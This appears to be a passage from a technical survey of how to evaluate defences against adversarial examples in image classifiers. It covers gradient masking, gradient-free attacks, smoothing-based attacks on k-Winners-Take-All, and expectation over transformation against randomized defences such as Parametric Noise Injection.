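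Croce and Hein include Square Attack in their set of attacks for models whose gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. Under ℓ∞, it was the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST models they tested. It was best on only one of their 28 CIFAR-10 models, a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, where it reduced accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient attack. Square Attack alone would be a poor substitute for the full set of attacks. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, it left accuracy at 71.43%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 0.53%.

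Carlini and colleagues use such comparisons to test for gradient masking. A gradient-free attack should almost always do worse on average than a gradient attack, and it should succeed alone on very few inputs. The second check is stricter, because two attacks can leave the same accuracy while succeeding on different images. A CIFAR-10 network that Uesato and colleagues trained with Mądry and colleagues' method passed both checks. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

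Croce and Hein's figures show how often the comparison of averages works. On nine of the 28 CIFAR-10 models, APGD with the cross-entropy loss overstated accuracy by more than ten percentage points compared with the full AutoAttack. Square Attack did better than this APGD on seven of the nine and on none of the other 19, so by this count the rule caught most of the bad evaluations and raised no false alarms. The two it missed were serious, though: in one, APGD left 59.09% accuracy, Square Attack 64.22% and AutoAttack 29.35%.

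When random search beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack missed something, but the defence may still be good. One of the seven models had 79.67% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 47.99% under Square Attack. Its scores were so large that rounding reduced most of the computed gradient to zero, as in the ballot classifiers. But its designers had reported 43.17% accuracy, only three points above the AutoAttack result. On MNIST, Square Attack did slightly better than the gradient attacks even on a model with a mathematical guarantee of at least 93.32% robust accuracy. The model's accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack and at least 94.88% under the gradient attacks, so both results were close to its true robust accuracy.

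### Two defences on which PGD and SPSA agreed

Agreement between the two types of attack is much weaker evidence than a violation of the rule. In the study by Gomes, PGD overstated the robustness of two variants of adversarial training, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. SPSA left them with almost the same accuracy as PGD did, so comparing the two attacks would have suggested that the PGD figures were sound. Croce and Hein attacked the same two defences with a wider range of methods. All the results in the table are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

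| Attack | Tested by | Adversarial Interpolation | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gomes | 73.5% | 67.5% |
| SPSA | Gomes | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| AutoAttack | Gomes | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | Croce and Hein | 71.40% | 64.42% |
| Square Attack | Croce and Hein | 66.88% | 59.12% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR loss | Croce and Hein | 49.40% | 48.96% |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | Croce and Hein | 37.54% | 37.29% |

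Changing the loss and targeting specific classes exposed most of the hidden adversarial examples, so the gradients contained useful information that ordinary PGD did not exploit. Square Attack found only a small share of those examples, but it beat APGD with the cross-entropy loss by about five points on both defences. The rule would therefore have produced a warning with Square Attack, though it produced none with SPSA.

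One reason is that Gomes ran a weak version of SPSA, with 256 samples and 15 steps. It left 12% accuracy on a briefly trained network with no defence, while PGD left 0%. On the nine other published defences in his study, SPSA left between 2.5 and 12.5 points more accuracy than PGD. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter showed no such gap, which was therefore suspicious. An evaluator can notice this only by running both attacks on other models, and even then the evidence is not conclusive. On a network trained with PGD at 16/255, SPSA left two points less accuracy than PGD, even though AutoAttack left 33%, only five points below PGD's 38%.

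Running SPSA for longer may not help, because it can fail for the same reason as PGD. In the one-dimensional example with a single strip, SPSA's evaluations, like other random steps, usually stay inside the strip, where the loss slopes the wrong way. Its estimate therefore points in the same wrong direction as the gradient, however many samples it averages.

Adversarial Interpolation did show two of the other warning signs. PGD with no limit on the perturbation still left 4% accuracy, and doubling the budget to 16/255 reduced accuracy only from 73.5% to 70%. Doubling the budget reduced accuracy by 26 to 34 points for the other published defences, except Feature Scatter.

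### Rounded and noisy outputs

Score-based attacks need scores that respond to small changes in the image. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wrote a deliberately trivial defence to show how easily a designer can remove this response. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the input, then replaces the highest score with 1 and all the others with 0. They were planning a contest between attackers and defenders, with a warm-up round that used fixed attacks. These included SPSA and the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label and moves along the border between two classes.

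The rounding stops SPSA. If the model gives the same label at both of SPSA's evaluation points, $f$ is the same at both and the gradient estimate is exactly zero. Square Attack keeps a change only if $f$ falls, so it would reject every square until one happened to cause an error. That makes it little better than blind sampling around its initial stripes. The noise stops the Boundary Attack by shifting the decision boundary slightly on every run.

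The noise also partly undoes the rounding. Averaged over many runs, the rounded output gives the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class, and this share changes gradually as the image changes. But small changes in the share can take many runs to detect. If the right label appears in 90% of runs and that share changes by one percentage point, it takes roughly 2,000 runs before the change and another 2,000 after it just to make the random error as small as the change. An evaluator with access to the whole model can use the scores from before the rounding instead.

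Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, proposed noise in the output as a serious defence against black-box attackers. An attack much like SPSA succeeded on all of 100 ImageNet images without the noise, on 73% with a noise variance of 0.0001, and on 2% with a variance of 0.01. Such small noise is effective because the attack divides the difference between two nearby scores by the distance between the points. If each score has noise with standard deviation σ and the attack averages $M$ repeats, the error in the measured slope is

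$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2\,\delta\sqrt M}.$$

Averaging a hundred repeats reduces the error tenfold. Making δ ten times larger does the same without extra queries, though the measured slope may then reflect the loss near the image less accurately.

Khan and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 samples restored a white-box attack but not the black-box attack ZOO, which estimates the gradient for individual pixels. They attribute ZOO's failure partly to the logarithm in its loss, because the average logarithm of a noisy probability differs from the logarithm of the true one. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm would remove this bias given enough samples, but the number needed can be very large when the model is confident. If the probability of the runner-up class is one in a million and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the attacker needs about a million repeats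 to reduce the random error to the size of the probability.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, added fresh Gaussian noise to the input of every query. Square Attack then compares two scores that differ partly because of the noise, so it keeps some changes that set the attack back and rejects some that would help it. Mistakes are most likely when the true difference in score is small compared with the effect of the noise.

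With noise of standard deviation 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 35.3% of ImageNet images. When it queried each candidate ten times and averaged the results, the failure rates fell to 12.1% and 17.1%, even though the same query limit left it far fewer candidates to try. Qin and colleagues describe the benefit of averaging as limited, because each further repeat adds less. For two attacks that estimate gradients, averaging under the same limit raised the failure rate on ImageNet.

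A limit on queries is reasonable for a service that hides its model, the setting Qin and colleagues had in mind, but it is the wrong standard for deciding whether a defence has removed adversarial examples. They report that adding noise to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised Square Attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0%. This increase might only reflect how much the noise disrupts the search, rather than a gain in robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks generally do badly on randomised models, so their failure there provides little evidence about gradient masking.

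An evaluator can sometimes remove the randomness instead of averaging over it. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attacks succeed when the random values are fixed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, fixed these values for three defences by resetting the random seed before every prediction. Score comparisons are then exact, so a search such as Square Attack can work normally.

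For two of the defences, accuracy under PGD was much the same with fixed and fresh noise, provided that randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, used at least about five copies. But DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, kept 88% accuracy under APGD with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Fixing the seed can therefore make a defence easier to break than the version its designers proposed, so the evaluator should also test any adversarial examples found this way against fresh noise.

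## Averaging over noise to recover a useful gradient: the k-Winners-Take-All defence

An evaluator can use a model's scores on many noisy copies of an image to build a more useful gradient than the model's own. The average loss over these copies changes smoothly as the image changes, even if the loss itself jumps, so PGD can follow its slope. The best-known use of this method is against the k-Winners-Take-All defence.

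### A network designed to have jumps

Most networks pass each layer's outputs through ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in the layer. For outputs $y_1,\dots,y_N$, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) gives

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

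The designer sets $k$ as a fixed share of $N$, the sparsity ratio γ, which was 0.1 or 0.2 in the main experiments.

ReLU switches a unit off as its value passes through zero, so the output changes continuously. Under k-WTA, a unit switches off when another unit overtakes it. At that moment both have the same value, $x^*$, which is usually well above zero. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the next layer's weights for the old and new winner, that layer's input jumps by

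$$(W_j-W_i)\,x^*.$$

A smaller γ raises the cut-off $x^*$, which makes the jumps larger. If a layer's values are normally distributed around zero, $x^*$ is about 1.28 standard deviations for γ = 0.1, 0.84 for γ = 0.2, and zero for γ = 0.5, where the jumps disappear.

The jumps are also very close together. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 outputs. With γ = 0.1 and the same normal distribution, the density of outputs near the cut-off is about 11,500 per standard deviation, so the smallest value kept is typically only 0.00009 standard deviations above the largest value set to zero. A tiny change to the image can swap the two, and a swap in an early layer alters the input to every later one. Between jumps the network is exactly linear, so its gradient exists almost everywhere, but each gradient is valid only in a tiny region.

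Such a network can still be trained with gradients. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is because different training images activate largely separate sets of units in a wide network. A small change to the weights then swaps units for only a few images at a time, and the jumps almost disappear in the total loss over all images. An attacker works on one image and gets no such averaging unless the attack adds it.

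### The robustness that the designers measured

Xiao and colleagues openly tried to hide adversarial examples, which they wanted to be "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences of this kind with BPDA, but they knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA that BPDA could use. They also argued that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer until the gradient was useless.

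Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and γ = 0.1, seemed to support this. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, including the two shown.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Transferred examples | PGD | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k-WTA | 89.3% | 62.6% | 13.3% | 13.1% |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 83.5% | 71.0% | 46.3% | 43.6% |
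| k-WTA, adversarially trained | 78.9% | 73.4% | 51.4% | 50.7% |

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, which is one of the 2018 warning signs. The black-box attacks did not do better, even when the adversarial examples were made on a separately trained copy of the same network. But the only black-box attacks in this comparison were transfer attacks, whose success depends on how closely the substitute network resembles the target.

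### The re-evaluation

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, including k-WTA. They suspected that k-WTA's designers had wrongly assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than attacks that use only scores or labels. As a counterexample, they gave an undefended network whose scores are very finely rounded. Like Goodfellow's staircase, this rounding defeats gradient attacks but not attacks that use finite differences.

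They also judged the transfer test to be weak evidence. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. PGD had run for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Two of the other attacks minimised ℓ2 distance although the budget was in ℓ∞. They should therefore have done much worse than PGD, but their results were often within a few percentage points of PGD's.

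Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps on the released networks. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved an image in a random direction, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, and plotted the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The lead repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the jumps at its edges.

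The final attack estimated a smoothed gradient at each step from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel. With an attack budget of 8/255, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary k-WTA network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The second result means k-WTA had made adversarial training worse. In the designers' tests, the adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under their strongest attack. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds real errors for the model to learn from, and k-WTA had weakened both the attack used in training and the one used for evaluation.

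Much of the attack's strength came from the roughly 2 million model queries it needed per image. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, left a k-WTA network with 20.44% accuracy. That was enough to reveal masked gradients, but not to show that almost no robustness remained.

### Why the average has a gradient

Let δ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and let $p_\sigma$ be its probability density. The smoothed loss at an image $x$ is the average loss over noisy copies,

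$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[L(x+\delta)\big]=\int L(u)\,p_\sigma(u-x)\,du.$$

Mathematicians call this operation a convolution of the loss with a Gaussian. In the integral, $x$ appears only inside the Gaussian density, which has a derivative everywhere. Moving the image slightly changes how much weight each point $u$ receives, and these weights change smoothly even where $L$ jumps. Differentiating the density gives

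$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[L(x+\delta)\,\delta\big]=\mathbb E\left[\frac{L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)}{2\sigma^2}\,\delta\right].$$

The second form uses the fact that δ and −δ are equally likely. It works better in practice because the subtraction removes the part of the loss that both points share, which would otherwise add a lot of random error. Both forms need only loss values, much like SPSA. *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Problems with Improved Complexities* (2020) uses the same identity, due to the statistician Charles Stein, to show that such estimates are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the gradient of the smoothed function.

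It is tempting to average the model's gradients at noisy points instead, since each gradient covers every pixel at once. For a loss without jumps, this gives the same answer. For a one-dimensional loss that jumps by $h_j$ at the points $a_j$, the correct slope is

$$L_\sigma'(v)=\mathbb E\big[L'(v+\delta)\big]+\sum_j h_j\,p_\sigma(a_j-v).$$

The average of the gradients is only the first term. It omits the jumps, and taking more samples doesn't help because random points miss them, as they did on Goodfellow's staircase. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022), a study of learning from simulated physics, illustrates this with a single step from one constant value to another. Every sampled gradient is zero, but the smoothed step has a slope everywhere.

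The formula Tramèr and colleagues print for their attack averages gradients, which would have this fault, but this is probably a misprint. Their text proposes estimating the gradient from finite differences, and the formula's division by σ makes sense only for loss values. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the robustness-testing library SecML-Torch, also describes the attack as querying the model without computing its gradient.

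### A staircase with numbers

A made-up loss shows the difference. Its overall trend is a gentle wave, and its detail is a staircase with steps of width $w$:

$$L(v)=\frac{P}{2\pi}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi v}{P}\right)-2w\,\operatorname{frac}\!\left(\frac vw\right),$$

where $\operatorname{frac}$ keeps only the fractional part of a number. Let $w=0.001$ and $P=0.1$. Near zero the trend rises with slope +1 towards a peak at $v=0.025$, inside a budget of 8/255. On each step, however, the loss falls with slope −1, and it jumps up by 0.002 at the start of the next step. An attack that follows the gradient goes the wrong way.

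At the middle of the first step, $v=0.0005$, the losses at a single pair of points 0.005 to either side differ by 0.0098 over a distance of 0.01, so the measured slope is +0.98. The table gives the exact averages for different amounts of Gaussian noise.

| Noise σ | Average of the gradients | Slope of the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.00025 | −1.00 | −0.14 |
| 0.0005 | −1.00 | +0.97 |
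| 0.005 | −1.05 | +0.95 |
| 0.025 | −1.71 | +0.29 |
| 0.05 | −1.99 | +0.007 |

With very little noise, the samples stay on one step and don't cross the jumps. Noise of half a step width is enough to recover the trend. With too much noise, the samples spread over several rises and falls of the wave, which cancel out. At σ = 0.05 the slope still has the right sign, but the attacker would need about a thousand pairs of samples to reduce the random error to the size of the slope. In a real network, that much noise also samples the loss far outside the ε-ball, where the best direction may be different.

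The two limits follow from one rule. Gaussian smoothing multiplies a wave of period $P$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}.$$

This factor is 0.7% when σ is half the period and 82% when σ is a tenth of it. A good σ is therefore at least half the width of the steps, but no more than about a tenth of the period of the trend the attacker wants to follow.

### From one dimension to an image

The noise moves an image by only about σ along any single direction, however long the whole noise vector is. This was enough for k-WTA. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.055, and the lead jumped repeatedly within that distance. The noise of 8/255, or 0.031, is more than half that distance, so it easily satisfies the half-step rule.

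The same noise would fail on the earlier made-up loss whose misleading slope fills one narrow strip, if that strip lay across a single direction towards a corner of the ball. With σ = ε, the smoothed slope at the clean image is about −1.1, which still has the wrong sign. The sign becomes right only when σ exceeds about twice ε. An evaluator who finds nothing at one noise scale should therefore try others before trusting the defence.

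The other difficulty is sampling, since an accurate estimate for a whole image takes thousands of pairs per step, as with SPSA. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) describes the same problem in training networks. Estimates from loss values have better theoretical guarantees than the usual shortcut for steps with no derivative, but their random error is large unless they use many samples. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) compares the two kinds of average for robots that push and grasp objects, where contact causes sudden changes. It also finds that averaging values handles jumps correctly but often gives noisier estimates than averaging gradients.

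The SecML-Torch tutorial repeats the k-WTA attack on a small scale, with 300 samples per step. On five images, accuracy was 100% under a version of PGD that returned the last point it reached, 60% under a version that returned the best point it had visited, and 20% under the smoothed attack. Five images are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference between the two versions of PGD shows why an evaluator should always keep the best point. On a jagged loss, an attack can find an adversarial example and lose it at the next step.

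### The Weierstrass transform attack

In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general method that can be added to existing attacks. They named it after the Weierstrass transform, which convolves a function with a Gaussian. At every PGD step, their attack draws 16 noisy copies of the current image with σ = 0.05, averages the gradients at those points and moves in the direction of the average's sign. They found that this σ worked best, because less noise had no smoothing effect and more noise made the copies too unlike the image to be informative.

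They tested six defences that produce a rugged loss. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), Learn2Perturb, SE-SNN and Weight-Covariance Alignment add random noise inside the network, so the attack on these four also averaged over the defence's own randomness. The other two, k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries, are deterministic. Anti-Adversaries puts an extra layer in front of a trained classifier. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with and without smoothing.

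| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

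Smoothing lowered accuracy in every case. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack by 15 to 24 percentage points for all six defences.

Some of the gain comes from extra computation, because a smoothed step uses 16 gradients and an ordinary step uses one. For the deterministic defences, ten smoothed steps take 160 gradients, so 100 ordinary steps are a fairer comparison than ten. In that comparison, smoothing still helped a great deal against k-WTA (33.1% versus 48.2%), but not against Anti-Adversaries on CIFAR-10 (43.9% versus 43.6%). On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it helped against both.

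Eustratiadis and colleagues count k-WTA among the defences that failed, but their attack left it with 30.7% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0.16%. The two networks may have differed, and Eustratiadis and colleagues used only 16 samples, compared with 20,000. But the most likely reason for the gap is that averaging gradients omits the jumps, which k-WTA has by design. Eustratiadis and colleagues' guarantee for the accuracy of the smoothed loss also assumes that the network's output has a limited slope, which isn't true of a network with jumps. Averaging still helped, presumably because the slopes of the small linear pieces scatter around the overall trend instead of all pointing the wrong way, as they do in the staircase. An evaluator who used only this attack would have overestimated k-WTA's robustness.

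Smoothing ZOO, which uses loss values one pixel at a time, lowered k-WTA's accuracy only from 70.2% to 64.5%. An attack that uses loss values therefore needs enough of them, over a wide enough distance, to find a direction for the whole image.

### Spiky losses in compression-based defences

An attacker can also get past a rugged loss by training a smooth substitute for the defence. *Keep It Real*, the study that replaced a compression model's gradient with random noise, also trained a U-Net (a network that outputs images) to imitate each compression model. Its attack ran the real defence forwards but computed gradients through the U-Net, as in BPDA.

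The study compared compression models that rebuild images with different degrees of realism. A realistic model replaces lost detail with plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree. HiFiC is a more realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable setting. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Compression model | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Defence's own gradient | U-Net's gradient |
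|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior's own gradient was useless to the attacker. Even an attack that ignored the defence did far better, which is one of the 2018 warning signs, and an attack using the substitute gradient reduced accuracy to almost zero. For the other models, the defence's own gradient worked best, so comparing it with the substitute showed no sign of masking.

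To check whether realism itself masks gradients, the study plotted the loss around attacked images and measured its standard deviation. This was 0.0544 for the classifier alone, 0.3343 for CRDR with low realism and 0.3156 with high realism. The study concluded that both settings mask gradients to some extent, but that realism doesn't add to the masking. This fits the attack results, but standard deviation is a crude measure of spikiness because a smooth, steep slope can have the same standard deviation as a jagged surface. The difference in loss between neighbouring points would distinguish them.

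The CRDR figures also fell under longer attacks. On a sample of 5,000 images, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 400 lowered accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22% with high realism and from 16.24% to 7.68% with low realism. Accuracy was still higher with high realism, but the 10-step attack had overstated it about twofold in both cases.

The study's adaptive attacks all used PGD with gradients from the defence or a substitute. The study treated averaging over random draws as unnecessary because the compression models are deterministic. But k-WTA is also deterministic, and an attack that averaged its loss over noisy copies of the image removed nearly all of its apparent robustness. CRDR is a good candidate for the same attack because its loss surface is about six times as variable as the classifier's.

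## Parametric Noise Injection: a defence that passed the checklist and still hid its gradients

k-WTA gives the same output every time it sees the same image, so the attacker had to supply the noise. Other defences draw fresh noise on every run, and the attacker then has to average over the defence's noise. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) is the best-known example, because its designers checked it against the five warning signs of 2018 and reported none of them.

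### Noise of a learned size

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add Gaussian noise to a network's weights or to the values passing between its layers. For a weight $v_i$ in layer $l$, the network uses

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_l\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_l^2),$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of that layer's weights. Training adjusts the coefficient $\alpha_l$ along with the weights, and the network draws new values of $\eta_i$ on every run.

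In ordinary training the coefficients shrank from 0.25 to less than 0.01, because noise makes the training images harder to classify. In adversarial training, when the attack also ran on the noisy network, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 kept much more noise in its first five layers, with coefficients of up to 0.77. When the attack ran without the noise, every coefficient but one fell to 0.006 or less. Perhaps the noise lowered the training loss mainly by weakening the training attack, much as FGSM training can lower its loss by distorting the gradient.

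At a budget of 8/255, the network with weight noise had 45.9% accuracy under seven steps of PGD, compared with 39.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was also about one percentage point higher.

### Averaging over the defence's own noise

An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the network for one draw of the noise, but the network classifies the finished image with another draw. What the attacker wants to raise is the average loss over all draws. Write $f(x,z)$ for the output on image $x$ with noise $z$. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average from $T$ independent draws:

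$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_z\big[L(f(x,z),y)\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[\nabla_x L(f(x,z),y)\big]\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L(f(x,z_t),y).$$

PGD then takes its step along this average. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network. The defence's designers had tried only a single gradient step. EOT reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a maximum perturbation of 0.031.

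Unlike smoothing a fixed model, EOT doesn't require the attacker to choose how much noise to add, because the defence has already set it. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over that noise. Averaging the gradients is safe if the loss is continuous for each draw, but if the defence also contains jumps, the average gradient omits them, as it did for k-WTA.

### How PNI passed

He et al. checked their defence against all five signs of obfuscated gradients and concluded that it showed none. PGD beat FGSM, transferred examples did worse than PGD, larger budgets lowered accuracy, and an unlimited budget lowered it to zero. For the random-sampling sign, they report no sampling and argue instead that gradient attacks break the network at larger budgets. That doesn't show whether random sampling inside the original ε-ball would find adversarial examples.

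The Parametric Noise Injection paper also argued that more PGD steps should eventually break a defence that relies on noisy gradients, whereas accuracy under PGD levelled off at about 40 steps. But accuracy can level off even when the gradients are noisy. Suppose that the gradient from one noise draw has the right sign for a pixel 55% of the time, and that PGD moves the pixel by 2/255 per step within a budget of 8/255. The pixel moves back and forth, and after about 40 steps its average position settles only 32% of the way to the best edge of the box. If each step instead averages the gradient over 25 draws, the sign is right about 74% of the time and the average position settles at 86%.

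Another result should have worried He and colleagues more. When they switched the noise off after training, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.5%, well below the 39.1% of ordinary adversarial training, so the learned weights alone were less robust than weights trained without noise. For a ResNet-56, however, the noise-free accuracy was 41.6%, slightly above the 40.1% of ordinary adversarial training. They considered whether the noise was only weakening the attack, but rejected the idea based on the checklist and the step test.

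### The re-evaluation with EOT

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained a ResNet-50 with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, first with one noise draw per step and then averaging over 25. They also fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on all 1,000 classes and attacked it with five draws per step. The table gives accuracy for weight noise with one coefficient per layer.

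| Network | Budget | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under PGD with EOT, an apparent gain of nearly ten points for the ResNet-50 at 4/255 became a loss of more than six. The other four ways of adding noise to this network also scored below the noise-free network under this attack, at both budgets.

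The effect on DeiT-S was smaller. Popovic and colleagues put noise in only one set of weights in each transformer block, and five draws make a weaker attack than 25. Under FGSM with EOT, DeiT-S still did slightly better with noise than without it. It did worse with noise only under PGD, by one to two points.

He et al. had also suggested a simpler check, reasoning that a defence which really regularises a network should improve accuracy under attack without sacrificing accuracy on clean images. PNI would pass this check too. At 4/255 it raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 78.1% to 82.0%, but the gain under attack still disappeared when the attack used EOT.

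The five signs compare one attack with another, and they are good at exposing an attack that has stopped working, but PNI only weakens PGD. A single noisy gradient still points in the right direction on average, so PGD does better with many steps than with one, and better with a large budget than with a small one, as it should when gradients are sound. The absence of the signs therefore doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients".

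The counterexample has a gap. Popovic and colleagues take the claim that PNI passed from the original paper, by He and colleagues, which made it only for CIFAR-10 networks and without any random sampling. Random sampling would probably not have changed the verdict, because random points in the ε-ball of a large photograph reach only the very closest boundaries, and a PGD attack that is only weakened should find those too.

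### Tests that repeat the draw

For a random defence, an evaluator can keep the image fixed and draw new noise each time. As with brute-force sampling, the simplest version is to rerun the model on each attacked image and record how often it is wrong.

Rand, the version of AutoAttack for random defences, omits this check and runs two APGD attacks with EOT. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that Rand counts an image as adversarial after one wrong prediction, so it may keep an image that the model usually classifies correctly. Choosing the candidate with the lowest accuracy over 20 runs made its results agree with those of PGD with EOT. *ADBM* (2024) also found PGD with EOT much stronger than AutoAttack with EOT on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, and suggests that randomness interferes with AutoAttack's rule for adjusting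 its step size.

Repeated gradients show how many draws an attack needs. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the gradients from two independent draws at the same image. If the gradients have similar lengths, the average of $K$ draws has a cosine similarity with the true average gradient of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}}.$$

With $c=0.5$, five draws give 0.91. With $c=0.01$, five draws give 0.22, and it takes about 420 to reach 0.9.

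The evaluator can also raise the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. Using more than ten draws did not significantly strengthen the attack on the defence in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019). In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD, as expected if a single draw were already a good guide. *DRIFT* clearly fails this check, because at 8/255 going from 10 to 20 draws removed another 6.3 points of accuracy.

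A curve that levels off shows only that more draws no longer help that attack. Suppose a defence picks one of two classifiers at random, and their gradients are equal and opposite. The average of the two gradients is zero however many draws the attack uses, yet a step in either direction may fool one classifier and so cause an error half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that PGD adapted to the randomness can give a false sense of security for defences of this kind. They used their own attack to show that such ensembles were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models.

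A high plateau does not always mean masking either. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even an attacker with unlimited draws cannot know which draw the model will use next, so some mismatch remains.

For these reasons, the evaluator should also attack the model with its randomness fixed. Carlini and colleagues advise bringing the randomness back slowly once that attack succeeds, and watching the success rate fall. Lucas and colleagues recommend that designers always evaluate a deterministic counterpart of a random defence.

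### Oscillatory predictive learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reports high robustness without adversarial training. Its network replaces ordinary units with oscillators, small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment over several steps. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify. The oscillators start from random positions on each run.

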